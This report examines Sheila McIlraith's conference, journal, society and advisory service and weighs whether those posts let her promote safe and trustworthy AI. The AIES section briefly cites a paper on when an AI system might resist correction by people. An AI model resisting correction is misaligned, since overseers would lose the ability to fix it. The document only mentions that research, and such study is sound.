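# Sheila McIlraith's service roles in the AI research community

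## Who Sheila McIlraith is and what service posts can do

Sheila McIlraith is a Canadian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and is a professor at the University of Toronto. She took her doctorate there in 1997 under Raymond Reiter, a leading figure in the use of logic in AI. Her thesis was on diagnosis, or how a program can infer what has gone wrong inside a device from the device's behaviour. She then spent a postdoctoral year at Stanford and the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and almost six years as a research scientist at Stanford, before returning to Toronto in November 2003. Her early field was knowledge representation (KR), the study of how to express knowledge in an explicit, usually logical, form that a machine can reason with. She also works on automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and more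 recently on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. She now also lists AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) as a research area on her home page.

Academics also do a lot of unpaid or barely paid work for their field, which universities call service. McIlraith has done it for more than twenty years. She has run paper selection for several conferences, edited for journals and presided over a scientific foundation. Since 2025 she has chaired the committee that oversees the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that reports every five years on AI and its effects. In this report, safe and trustworthy AI means AI that avoids causing harm and whose behaviour people can understand, predict and check. Whether McIlraith's service could have helped bring it about depends on what the holder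 of each post can decide.

### How a research field governs itself

AI researchers decide among themselves which results are good and which topics deserve attention. They do this mainly through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper and advise on whether to publish it. Societies, conferences and journals organise the reviewing, and they need people to run them.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs one of the field's main general conferences, is a fair example. Under its bylaws, voting members elect twelve councilors, four a year for three-year terms, and a president-elect, who spends two years in that role, two as president and two as past-president. Councilors and officers sit on an unpaid Executive Council, which controls the society's business. Separate committees do the detailed work, such as planning the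 conferences and choosing the society's fellows.

This divides power among many people, and the growth of conferences has divided it further. Jenkins and Taylor (2026), in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, describe nearly 26,000 submitted papers, around 70,000 authors and a reviewing committee of more than 28,000 people. They conclude that researchers can no longer run AI conferences in their spare time and that the conferences now need a large permanent organisation. The one or two people in charge of reviewing on that scale can set rules and appoint deputies, but they cannot read the papers.

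### Six kinds of post

A program chair, alone or with a partner, is responsible for a conference's reviewing, paper selection and technical programme. Under the *Bylaws (2)* of PRICAI, a Pacific Rim AI conference, program chairs plan the technical programme and appoint the program committee, the body of reviewers, with the advice and consent of the general chairs and a steering committee. PRICAI's general chair, whom some conferences call the conference chair, answers for the overall running of the event and heads its organising committee. AAAI also separates the two roles, and its *Conference Organizers* list for the 2025 meeting includes a separate chair of the society's conference committee. McIlraith has been both a program chair and a conference chair. She was program co-chair of AAAI-18, the society's 2018 conference, and conference co-chair of ICAPS-24, the 2024 meeting of the leading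 conference on automated planning. Only the AAAI-18 post made her responsible for choosing papers.

Society office means serving as an officer of a society or, more loosely, as an elected councilor. AAAI's president supervises the society's affairs, presides over the council and, with its approval, appoints the chairs of standing committees, while a councilor has one vote among many. McIlraith was an AAAI councilor from 2007 to 2010. She was president of KR Inc., the non-profit scientific foundation behind the international conferences on knowledge representation and reasoning, but that role may not have the same powers as AAAI's presidency. According to KR Inc.'s *About KR Inc*, the foundation distinguishes between its corporate officers, board of directors and steering committee because the law requires it.

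An AAAI Fellowship is a lifelong honour, not an office, that the society gives to a few researchers each year for sustained contributions. According to AAAI, members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine existing fellows, led by the past-president, generally picks five to ten. The title carries no vote or budget, but it makes fellows eligible for the selection committee, on which McIlraith served from 2019 to 2021.

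Journals divide the work between an editor-in-chief, who runs the journal, and associate editors, who take charge of individual submissions. Edith Elkind is one of three editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR). According to Northwestern Engineering's *Elkind Reflects on Her Role as JAIR Editor-in-Chief*, she handles five to seven submissions a week, and either rejects each one at once or passes it to an associate editor. She also recruits the associate editors. JAIR's *Volume 82 Masthead* lists more than a hundred of them, including McIlraith, so each sees only a small share of the submissions that the editors-in-chief pass on. Associate editors can steer the journal towards a topic through a special track, which is a set of papers on one theme. A group that includes a current or former associate editor may propose one, but the editors-in-chief make the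 final decision.

McIlraith holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The chair is a funded research appointment under Canada's national AI strategy and is named after CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Professors with such a chair decide what their own group works on and which students join it, but the chair gives them no say over anyone else's papers.

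Advisory bodies vary the most in how much control they have. McIlraith joined the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in 2025. The council meets monthly by video call and, according to CIFAR, offers CIFAR "advice and guidance" on the delivery of a research programme, which leaves the decisions to CIFAR. AI100's Standing Committee has more control over its project, although the Study Panel, the researchers who write each report, decides the answers. According to AI100, the committee frames the questions for each report and recruits the panel.

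### McIlraith's main posts

McIlraith's own CV is the fullest record of this service, and the organizations involved confirm most of the larger posts. AAAI (2023) names McIlraith and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University as the program chairs of AAAI-18, and AAAI announced her fellowship, along with five others, in 2011. CIFAR (2025) lists her as a member of the CAISI council. *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute*, a CIFAR profile by Vollick (2023), confirms the research chair. The best support for the KR Inc. and ICAPS-24 posts is *Sheila McIlraith*, a biography from CAIAC, the Canadian AI association. It is a weaker check than a conference's own list of chairs because such biographies usually draw on information from their subjects.

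The dates below are those of the CV. A dash marks a post that rests on the CV alone.

| Dates | Post | Kind of post | Other record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Program co-chair, International Semantic Web Conference | Conference programme | CAIAC |
| 2004–2012 | Associate editor, *Artificial Intelligence* | Journal editing | CAIAC, without dates |
| 2007–2010 | Member, AAAI Executive Council | Society office | – |
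| 2008–2009 | Member, AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures | Advisory body | – |
| 2011 | AAAI Fellow | Honour | AAAI |
| 2012 | Program co-chair, KR2012 | Conference programme | CAIAC |
| 2015–2016 | President, KR Inc. | Society office | CAIAC, without dates |
| 2015–2025 | Associate editor, JAIR | Journal editing | JAIR, without dates |
| 2018 | Program co-chair, AAAI-18 | Conference programme | AAAI |
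| 2018– | Member, AI100 Standing Committee; chair from 2025 | Advisory body | AI100, as chair |
| 2019– | Canada CIFAR AI Chair, Vector Institute | Funded research chair | Vollick |
| 2024 | Conference co-chair, ICAPS-24 | Running of a conference | CAIAC |
| 2025– | Member, CAISI Research Council | Advisory body | CIFAR |

### From holding a post to changing a field

Suppose someone claims that these posts placed McIlraith to promote safe and trustworthy AI. Read literally, that asks only whether she had the means. But the claim would hardly be worth making unless she also used them and something came of it, so it is better to spell out all three premises:

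1. Discretion: the post gave her a say over papers, topics, people or money.
2. Use: she used that say in favour of work on safe and trustworthy AI.
3. Effect: her use of it changed what researchers then did.

Discretion is the easiest to establish. Written rules and accounts by people who have done the job are good evidence of it if they concern the right body and roughly the right year. Jenkins and Taylor's account of 2026 is only a rough guide to AAAI-18, because the conference has grown so much since then. McIlraith also shared her discretion with others. She had a co-chair at AAAI-18 and one vote on the AAAI council.

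To show that McIlraith used a post to promote AI safety, one needs a decision that can be traced to her. Examples would be a call for papers she drafted with safety as a heading, a special track she proposed, or a co-chair's recollection that she pressed for a particular speaker. Safety papers in a programme aren't enough, since authors choose what to submit and reviewers mostly judge what they get. The society's stated aims aren't enough either. AAAI now gives its mission as to "advance and integrate safe and responsible AI", and if that counted, everyone who ever volunteered for it would be a promoter of safety. The special track on AI alignment at AAAI's 2025 conference, which had its own call for papers, is better evidence of this kind, and whoever chose to set it up could fairly claim to have used a post for safety. But that was seven years after AAAI-18, under other chairs.

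The effect of a service post is much harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If safety papers at a conference became more common after her term, that would prove little without a comparison with similar conferences, because interest in AI safety grew across the whole field in these years. Without her, another senior researcher would usually have held the same post and might have made much the same choices. Convincing evidence would be more specific, such as authors who say that a track drew them into the subject, or a funder who changed a programme because of a report.

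### Service and safety research side by side

Much of McIlraith's technical work on safety concerns side effects. A side effect is a change that an AI system causes while pursuing its goal, but that isn't part of the goal and that people may not want. For example, a household robot with the goal of clearing the kitchen table might sweep everything into a drawer, including the car keys that someone had left out for the morning. The robot has achieved its goal, but the owner can't find the keys and is late for work. The owner hadn't thought to specify that the keys should stay where they could be found, and nobody could list every such condition in advance.

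The earliest papers on avoiding side effects in McIlraith's CV are from 2021. One was a workshop paper on planning with Toryn Klassen. Another, with Parand Alizadeh Alamdari as first author, proposed that a system avoid side effects by considering others. Fuller versions of both followed in 2022. So McIlraith held the two posts in this list that sound most powerful, president of KR Inc. until 2016 and her role at AAAI-18 in February 2018, before she had published on side effects.

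That makes such use of those posts less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a program chair can favour a subject without publishing on it. There are also signs of an earlier interest. In March 2019, a year after AAAI-18, she gave a talk at Toronto's Centre for Ethics called "Making Good Decisions and Getting AI to Do the Same", followed by several more on responsible AI that year. In 2008–2009, she sat on AAAI's panel on long-term AI futures. Eric Horvitz, who proposed AI100, traces the origins of that study to this panel. Her membership shows that she took part in such discussions, but not what she argued for.

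Reading "trustworthy" broadly would also give her safety research an earlier start, but it would make a large part of classical AI count as safety research, and almost anyone who ran a conference in the field would have promoted it. Several pieces of her work fit the words "understand, predict and check". In 2000 she published on the ramification problem, the difficulty of stating in logic all the indirect effects of an action, which is related to the problem of side effects. Her work on diagnosis helps people understand why a system has failed, and in 2009 she co-wrote a paper on using planning for verification, or checking that a system behaves as it should.

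On the narrower reading, only her later posts coincide with her safety research: the last years of her JAIR editorship, the CIFAR chair, ICAPS-24, the CAISI council and the chair of AI100's Standing Committee. Of these, the AI100 post has the most influence over topics and people.

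## Choosing the programme of the AAAI-18 conference

As program co-chairs of AAAI-18, McIlraith and Kilian Weinberger were responsible for selecting the conference's papers and deciding which subjects to encourage. The conference took place in New Orleans from 2 to 7 February 2018, but most of the selection work happened the previous autumn.

### From the call for papers to the decisions

Authors could register for AAAI-18 from 1 July 2017, as Wright (2017) announced in *Blue Sky Ideas Track at Thirty-Second AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. They had to submit an abstract by 8 September and the full paper by 11 September. ConfIDent's *The 32. Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) 2018*, an entry in a database of academic events, reproduces the main rules from the call for papers. No author could appear on more than ten submissions or join a paper after it was submitted.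 Papers could have up to seven pages of text, plus an eighth page for references only. Anyone who submitted a placeholder instead of a real abstract lost the right to submit the paper.

Reviewing was double-blind, so reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities. From 16 to 19 October, authors could respond to the initial reviews and correct any misreading before the decision. Decisions went out on 9 November.

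In its preface to the proceedings, AAAI reports 3,800 valid submissions, then a record for the conference, and 938 accepted papers, or 24.7 percent. AAAI-26 drew about seven times as many submissions. To cover all 3,800 in the 59 days between the paper deadline and the decisions, the two co-chairs would each have had to read 32 papers a day, even if they split them. A co-chair who wanted more papers on some subject could hardly get them by overruling reviewers one paper at a time. She had more influence earlier, when she and her fellow co-chair were deciding how to divide up the programme and what to ask authors for.

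### The co-chairs' own changes

According to AAAI's page for the conference, McIlraith and Weinberger made two such decisions, folding the Cognitive Systems and Computational Sustainability tracks into the main technical programme. Cognitive systems research studies and builds programs that combine several human-like abilities, such as reasoning and language. Computational sustainability applies computing to environmental and social problems, such as where to put hydropower dams in the Amazon basin. The co-chairs promised "distinguished oversight" of the reviews in these areas, presumably to protect papers from reviewers who didn't know the subject. Both subjects kept their own headings in the proceedings (AAAI, 2018), and the computer science bibliography dblp lists 14 papers under sustainability. The merger shows how programme chairs can change a subject's place in a conference, but it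 has little to do with safety.

They also started an Emerging Topics programme to encourage submissions and build a community around a new area. Its first topic was human-AI collaboration, which is research on AI systems that work with people on a shared task. AAAI described the goal as systems that "complement and enhance, rather than supplant, human capabilities". Ece Kamar and Julie Shah co-chaired the programme, which ran through Monday 5 February with four half-hour invited talks and 21 papers.

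Ross Knepper of Cornell spoke about robots that communicate with human teammates through actions as well as words. Kobi Gal of Ben-Gurion University described systems that support groups of people online, including students in a classroom and volunteers on a citizen science site. Matthew Taylor of Washington State University talked about speeding up reinforcement learning with human demonstrations and feedback, even when the people giving them make mistakes. Devi Parikh of Georgia Tech argued that people need a "Theory of AI's Mind", a working knowledge of a system's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

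If all 21 papers were among the 938 accepted at AAAI-18, they made up 2.2 percent of the total, but it isn't certain that they all were. dblp lists only 11 papers under human-AI collaboration, and even those may not match Monday's programme. One of them, *Anchors*, a paper on explanations, appears in a Wednesday session in an attendee's notes (Abel, 2018, *AAAI 2018 Notes*). The other papers may be listed under related headings, such as humans and AI. Either way, the programme was a small part of the conference, although four invited talks and a day of its own gave it more prominence than the number of papers suggests.

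Subbarao Kambhampati, then AAAI's president, devoted his presidential address to "human-aware" AI, meaning systems that take account of the people around them. His slides, *AAAI Presidential Address* (2018), refer the audience to the AAAI-18 track on human-AI collaboration. He may have urged the co-chairs to take up the subject, or he may just have been glad that they did.

### Was human-AI collaboration safety work?

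Some of the programme dealt with making AI easier to understand and predict, including by modelling people's minds. A robot's model of a task may differ from its human partner's, so that a plan that is sensible under the robot's model baffles the person. Kambhampati discussed this problem in his address. One remedy is for the robot to choose a plan closer to what the person expects, even if it is less efficient. People can then anticipate what the robot will do and notice sooner when something has gone wrong. McIlraith later took up a related subject in a project on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

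Explanation is another link. *Anchors*, by Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, proposed explaining a model's prediction with a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce it. For example, a loan officer might learn that the model rejects almost anyone with a certain combination of income and debt, and could ask whether that is a good reason. In the same group of papers, Gagan Bansal and Daniel Weld worked on finding "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model is confident and wrong. These errors are especially dangerous because the model's confidence gives the user no warning.

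Making people trust a system more is useful only if the system deserves it. Parikh's proposal addresses this well, since someone who knows a system's weaknesses will know when not to rely on it. But researchers can also improve collaboration without making anything safer. Gal's work on citizen science aimed to keep volunteers contributing, and another paper in the group, by Samer Nashed and Joydeep Biswas, used human corrections to improve a robot's maps. Both are worthwhile, but neither is mainly about preventing harm. A system that collaborates smoothly with its user can still harm bystanders, and better collaboration makes things worse if the user has bad intentions.

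The clearest sign that the organisers had trustworthiness in mind is the call for papers, which in ConfIDent's copy lists "Trustable and Explainable AI" first among nine topics. The other eight include human-agent negotiation, human-in-the-loop planning and team formation, so the list almost certainly belonged to the Emerging Topics programme and not to the conference as a whole. AAAI's general description of the scope of AAAI-18 ranged from search and planning to deep learning and highlighted applications in healthcare, sustainability, transportation and commerce, but did not mention safety or trust.

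McIlraith used the post to promote trustworthy AI in the broad sense, by helping to start a programme that explicitly invited papers on it. She shares the credit with Weinberger, and with Kamar and Shah, who may well have written the list of topics. This is weaker evidence that she promoted safety in the narrower sense of avoiding harm. Several of the AAAI-18 papers closest to that sense appeared under ordinary headings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, appeared under machine learning methods. A shield checks a learning system's actions against a formal safety rule and blocks or corrects those that would break it. Rachel Freedman and colleagues' paper on adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to human values appeared under humans and AI. There is no reason to think that the program chairs had to encourage anyone to write these papers or to judge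 them good.

The same caution applies to the invited speakers. Besides Kambhampati, AAAI listed Yejin Choi, Charles Isbell, Zoubin Ghahramani, Cynthia Dwork, Joe Halpern and Percy Liang. Dwork spoke on discrimination and bias, according to Abel, and Liang's talk on evaluating machine learning covered robustness against attacks. Program chairs usually have a large say in such invitations, but Dwork and Liang were such obvious choices for a big AI conference in 2018 that other chairs might easily have invited them too.

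### The debate about logic

AAAI-18 also held the conference's first Oxford-style debate, on the motion "Advances in Machine Learning have displaced the need for logic in AI." AAAI assigned Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Bart Selman of Cornell to argue for the motion, and Gary Marcus of New York University and Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova to argue against it. Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia moderated. The organisers told the speakers to argue their side forcefully regardless of their own views, so the speeches do not reliably reflect those views.

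According to Abel's notes, Selman began with John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who had hoped to build intelligent machines from a large store of logical knowledge and a method of inference. Selman said it might be impossible to write all this knowledge down by hand, because so much of what people know consists of exceptions to rules. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, had instead learned to play superb chess by playing against itself. Dietterich added that most concepts have no exact definition and that logical inference ignores context. For example, the rule "if you rob a bank, you will have money" implies that anyone who robbed a bank has money, but they don't if the police caught them at the door.

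Marcus replied that a person who sees an unfamiliar yarn dispenser, a bowl with a stick on top and yarn wound round it, understands it at once without needing a million pictures of others. Rossi argued for combining the two approaches. She said AI systems would have to deal with people and explain themselves to them, and would need abstract symbols to do so.

The most interesting remarks for safety came from the side that was supposed to be against logic. Selman pointed out that a human chess player told not to move a pawn for the next three moves could obey, and that Deep Blue, an older program built on search, could also take the rule into account, but a deep network of the time could not. Dietterich said in closing that researchers needed ways to constrain and test systems with background knowledge in order to build ones people could be confident in. Much of what people want from a safe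 system is being able to give it a new rule and check that it follows it. Both speakers were describing the networks of 2018, whereas today's models take instructions in plain language.

The debate's motion was about methods, and safety came up only in passing. A debate between logic and machine learning suited a conference co-chaired by McIlraith, who came from knowledge representation, but AAAI credits the event to the conference and not to her. AAAI held a second debate in 2019, with Leyton-Brown again as moderator, on whether machine learning or "good, old fashioned AI" would matter more for systems that act autonomously.

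### The ethics conference next door

People at AAAI-18 could also hear about the dangers of AI at the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had founded. Its subjects included value alignment, bias, regulation and the loss of jobs, according to AI Magazine's *Fall News from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). It opened on 1 February with a public panel on superhuman intelligence at Tulane University, then moved to the AAAI-18 hotel for two days of talks.

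The AIES conference chose its own papers. Its programme guide, *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists four programme chairs: Rossi for AI, Gary Marchant for law, Huw Price for philosophy and Jason Furman for jobs. McIlraith was not a programme chair or a member of the steering or programme committees. The session on value alignment included a paper by Ryan Carey on when an AI system might resist correction by people, a safety question even on the narrowest definition. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

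The ethics conference sold out, but it was much smaller than AAAI-18. Koenig, Das and colleagues (2018), in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, counted 162 submissions, about one for every 23 that McIlraith and Weinberger received. The conference also gave the AAAI-18 co-chairs a reason not to add a safety track, since authors with a paper on value alignment already had somewhere to send it. The lack of such a track is therefore poor evidence that McIlraith was uninterested in the subject. She also can't take credit for what the ethics conference did.

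*Reports of the Workshops of the 32nd AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Bouchard, Bouchard and colleagues, 2018) lists a workshop on engineering dependable and secure machine learning among the 15 held with AAAI-18. The month after the conference, AAAI's spring symposia at Stanford included one on ethics, safety and trustworthiness, organised by Rossi, Brent Venable and Toby Walsh.

### AAAI's later safety tracks

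By its 2023 conference, AAAI had a separate technical track for safe and robust AI, alongside the main track and one on AI for social impact. Its topics included safe learning and control, unfamiliar conditions, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. Authors submitted in the usual way but had to select the track. AAAI (2022) listed the track's co-chairs as Chuchu Fan of MIT, Ashkan Jasour of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University.

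For the 2024 conference, AAAI broadened the name to "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" and added the topics of transparency, fairness and problems with generative AI, such as made-up answers and leaks of private information. Fan stayed on as a co-chair, and Tatsunori Hashimoto joined her. The track on AI alignment followed at the 2025 conference.

These tracks were openly devoted to safety, which the 2018 Emerging Topics programme had covered only in part. Some subjects overlap with those of 2018. The 2023 call for papers included "Safe Human-Machine Interaction", and the 2024 call included explainability, which the 2018 list of topics had also named. But the first track came five years later, after a great deal of public worry about AI, and AAAI could have created it without any influence from AAAI-18. Giving McIlraith some of the credit would require evidence from Fan and her colleagues,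 or from whoever first proposed the track to AAAI, that the 2018 programme had influenced them.

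## Society office, journal editing and the AAAI fellowship

McIlraith was president of KR Inc., a foundation far smaller than AAAI, in 2015 and 2016. It mainly runs the KR conference, which started in 1989. KR Inc.'s *Past KR Conferences* describes the conference as more intimate than the general AI conferences. The foundation also supports a few related meetings. According to KR Inc.'s *Related Conferences and Workshops*, since 1996 these have officially included a workshop on description logics, which are formal languages for defining categories and the relations between them.

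### What the president of KR Inc. could do

The foundation has very little money. Civic Intelligence's *Principles of Knowledge Representation & Reasoning Inc*, an online copy of its US tax returns, shows that it had assets of $71,442 at the end of 2015. In 2016 it took in $3,914 and spent $26,787, all but $930 of it on that year's conference in Cape Town. In 2017 the foundation's only charitable spending was $2,000 to support students at a conference on logic programming. The officers were unpaid and worked about an hour a week. A president who wanted to promote safety research could perhaps have funded a workshop or students' travel, but not a research programme.

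The president of KR Inc. doesn't choose the papers for the KR conferences, which would have been a more important role. Each conference has its own program chairs. dblp lists Chitta Baral, James Delgrande and Frank Wolter as the editors of the 2016 proceedings, *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, and a conference's chairs usually edit its proceedings. KR Inc. also has awards, sponsorship and publicity committees that support its steering committee, so the steering committee probably makes most of the lasting decisions about the series. McIlraith sat on the steering committee from 2004 to 2006 and again from 2010 to 2018, much longer than she was president. She has been on the board of directors since 2021.

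None of these records describes a particular decision she made as president, and the dates of her term are uncertain. McIlraith's CV gives her term as 2015–2016, followed by two years as past president. CAIAC's *Expert profile*, written soon after AAAI-18, also lists her as past president. But the tax return for 2015 lists Thomas Eiter of the Vienna University of Technology as president, and the one for 2016 lists Baral. If each return gives only one of the year's presidents, McIlraith could have taken over from Eiter during 2015 and handed over to Baral during 2016, which would mean she served less than two years.

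### KR2012 and the conference's later interest in safety

McIlraith had a more direct say over papers as program co-chair of KR2012, because KR is small enough for its chairs to know the submissions much better than she and Weinberger could at AAAI-18. Even in 2023, according to KR Inc.'s *Preface* (2023), the main programme received only 339 submissions, less than a tenth of the AAAI-18 total, and accepted 80.

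KR2012 took place nine years before McIlraith's first papers on side effects, when safety was not yet a recognised topic in knowledge representation. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Baral and De Giacomo, 2015), a survey of what was "hot" in the field, does not mention safety. The closest subject it covers is verification, in which Baral and De Giacomo saw growing interest. They also cited a talk McIlraith gave at KR 2014 on the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world.

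By 2023 the conference had a tutorial on the causal foundations of safe AI, by Francis Rhys Ward and Tom Everitt, and workshops on machine ethics and on explainable systems based on logic. Its special session on KR and machine learning was attracting more interest, which the KR Inc. program chairs attributed partly to work on explainable AI. McIlraith was then on the board and was one of 28 area chairs. If the area chairs shared the submissions evenly, she oversaw the reviewing of about 12. But Nicolas Schwind and Serena Villata selected the workshops and tutorials from other researchers' proposals, so they and those researchers have a much clearer claim to the credit than she does.

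### Does knowledge representation make AI more trustworthy?

One could still argue that KR itself makes AI more trustworthy, so anyone who keeps the field going is helping. The argument starts from how a knowledge-based system works. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a knowledge base, which is a collection of sentences in a formal language about some part of the world, and a set of procedures that draw conclusions from those sentences. The sentences describe the world without specifying how the procedures should use them.

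They give the example of a medical system that does not prescribe an effective drug because the patient is allergic to that class of drugs. A doctor who asks why can see each step: the patient is allergic to penicillins, amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the patient should not have amoxicillin. If the allergy was a clerical error, the doctor can delete the sentence about it and leave the rest of the system alone. If the procedures are sound, meaning they derive only true conclusions from true premises, someone who has checked the premises can rely on the conclusions. A neural network might also learn to avoid the drug, but what it has learned about allergies is spread over a huge number of numerical settings, so there is no sentence for the doctor to delete.

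This works less well outside simple examples. Delgrande and colleagues note that researchers still don't fully know how to represent and reason with ordinary statements such as "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly". The information in a knowledge base is often incomplete or wrong. Reasoning with it can take far too long, and in some logics no procedure can answer every question. Designers therefore often restrict what the language can express, or accept procedures that are unsound or miss some conclusions. If a procedure is unsound, the doctor can't trust a conclusion just because the premises are true.

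For safety, the worst problem is what the knowledge base leaves out. An inspector could read every sentence in the kitchen robot's knowledge base, find them all true, and still not notice that none of them is about leaving the car keys where their owner can find them. Inspection is good at catching written mistakes but much worse at catching omissions.

The bigger objection is that today's leading AI systems learn what they know from data, rather than having developers write it down in logic. Delgrande and colleagues concede that KR has "not kept pace" with machine learning. They believe any general theory of intelligence will need explicit representations, but accept that whether a generally intelligent system must be built on them is an open question. KR Inc.'s *The International Conference on Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* claims only that knowledge can "often" take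 an explicit form. If the most powerful systems have no knowledge base, the ability to inspect one does little to make those systems safe.

Many KR researchers respond by trying to combine the two approaches. In an invited talk at KR 2023, Luc De Raedt of KU Leuven proposed starting with a logic, adding probabilities and then using neural networks to supply some of the basic facts. In a self-driving car, for example, a network might detect whether a pedestrian is ahead, and a written rule would make the car brake if so. An engineer can check the rule, but the car may still hit a pedestrian the network fails to detect.

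Another idea is to give learned systems something reliable to consult. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), which came out of an AAAI workshop with more than 50 researchers, argues that AI lacks verifiable, general-purpose sources of knowledge, and that detecting false information still depends heavily on human experts. A good source would help people check a model's output, but it would help much less with a model that has its facts right and pursues the wrong goal.

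KR can therefore help with some parts of trustworthy AI, especially explanation and checking. These advantages come from building AI on explicit knowledge, an idea of McCarthy's that dates from 1959, and they would have been the same if Eiter or Baral had been president instead of McIlraith.

### What an associate editor decides

An editor-in-chief of JAIR might pass McIlraith, or another associate editor, a paper on how to stop household robots from causing side effects. At most computer science journals, the associate editor then chooses two or three reviewers, reads their reports and decides, or recommends, whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it.

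The choice of reviewers can matter a lot. A planning specialist might complain that the robot takes longer to find a plan than it would with existing methods, while a safety researcher might think the delay is well worth it if the keys stay where they are. If they disagree, the associate editor has to judge whose view matters more. She has more influence over that paper than a program chair has over most papers at a big conference.

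McIlraith handled papers for nearly two decades, first at *Artificial Intelligence* and later at JAIR. She also served on the editorial boards of JAIR from 2003 to 2005 and AAAI's *AI Magazine* from 2014 to 2018, though board members do not necessarily handle papers.

It is hard to find out whether she used these posts to help safety research. Many journals keep the handling editor's name confidential, and neither her CV nor JAIR's masthead links her to particular submissions. Even a list of the published papers she handled wouldn't show whether she favored safety papers or received more good ones, because it would leave out the rejected submissions.

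Guest editing is easier to trace, because guest editors are named on an issue about a single subject. McIlraith's CV lists two such issues, one of the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 2007 on expressing common sense in logic, and one of *Artificial Intelligence* in 2011 in honour of McCarthy. She and Leora Morgenstern also published an article on his legacy in *Artificial Intelligence* that year. Common sense matters for safety, since a robot with more of it would know, for example, that people need their car keys. But McCarthy and his followers wanted it mainly to make machines intelligent, so McIlraith need not have had safety in mind when she took on either issue.

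### The prize-winning JAIR paper

In 2023, McIlraith, Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen and Richard Valenzano won the IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize for their 2022 paper on reward machines. The prize goes each year to an outstanding paper published in JAIR in the previous five years.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has to work out from experience what earns a reward. A reward machine sets out the rule behind the rewards as a series of stages, with events that move the program from one stage to another. If a robot has to fetch a coffee and deliver it to an office, the first stage lasts until it has the coffee and the second until it reaches the office, and only then does it get the reward. The program can use this structure to learn the two parts separately, so it needs less practice.

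People can also read the stages and check whether they describe the task they had in mind. The paper therefore brings some of KR's openness to a learning system, although the robot's learned way of getting from the coffee machine to the office may still be hard to inspect.

The paper appeared while McIlraith was an associate editor of JAIR, but the prize was for her research and is not evidence of how she handled other people's submissions. Journals normally don't let editors handle their own submissions.

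### The AAAI fellowship and the committees with votes

McIlraith became an AAAI fellow in 2011, a decade before her work on side effects. At the time she was best known for semantic web services, and she had also done substantial work on diagnosis and planning. A program that books a trip through several websites needs a description of what each one sells, what information it requires and what will happen after payment. McIlraith and others proposed writing these descriptions in a formal language, so that programs could find such services and combine them without human help. Her 2001 article on the subject with Tran Cao Son and Honglei Zeng became the most cited paper in the first 25 years of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, according to her CV.

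A precise description of what a web service does makes it easier to predict what will happen when a program uses it, so this work has some connection to trustworthy AI in the broad sense. The fellowship may also have made people more willing to listen when she later spoke about safety, but her reputation came mostly from her research.

Unlike the fellowship, her seat on AAAI's Executive Council from 2007 to 2010 gave her a vote, although under the current bylaws it would have been one of at least 15. Her term overlapped with the society's panel on long-term AI futures, and she served on both, but this is not evidence that she proposed the panel. From 2018 to 2021 she was on AAAI's conference committee, which was probably a better place than the council to press for a safety track. AAAI first called for papers for such a track in 2022, the year after she left. Members may have discussed the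 idea before then, and if so she may have supported it.

As a member of the Fellows Selection Committee from 2019 to 2021, McIlraith had a vote on whose work the society honoured. At the usual rate, the committee would have chosen between 15 and 30 fellows in that time. Electing someone for research on AI safety would have shown younger researchers that the subject could lead to a respectable career. But if the committee decided by majority, she would have needed votes from four of the other eight members.

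She also joined the committee for the Allen Newell Award in 2018 and chaired it in 2021. AAAI and ACM give this award for a career's work that spans computer science or connects it with other disciplines. The chair can lead the discussion and perhaps encourage colleagues to nominate people from neglected subjects. But like the fellows committee, an award committee normally chooses among nominees, so even the chair cannot select a safety researcher whom nobody has nominated.

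## The CIFAR chair and advisory posts on the effects of AI

McIlraith became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and joined the Vector Institute in September 2019, a year and a half after AAAI-18. The chair gave her money to do her own safety research.

### The Canada CIFAR AI Chair

The chairs are part of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, which the federal government launched in 2017 with C$125 million and asked CIFAR to lead. The government wanted to keep top AI researchers in Canada and attract others when technology companies were hiring many of them away from universities. Most holders work with one of three institutes: Vector, Mila in Montreal or Amii in Edmonton. Each chair funds a professor's research, including the students who do much of it. Appointments usually last five years and can be renewed, so McIlraith is probably in her second term.

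Her first papers on side effects appeared two years into the first term. These are the main safety papers that McIlraith has listed since then, with the year of the fullest version:

- *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022): a way to find plans that reach a goal while interfering as little as possible with what others can do.
- *Be Considerate* (2022): a way to make a learning program's reward depend partly on how others fare after it has acted.
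- *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022): a warning about planners that rely on a model of the world learned from data.
- *Epistemic Side Effects* (2023): an extension of the idea to unwanted changes in what people know or believe.
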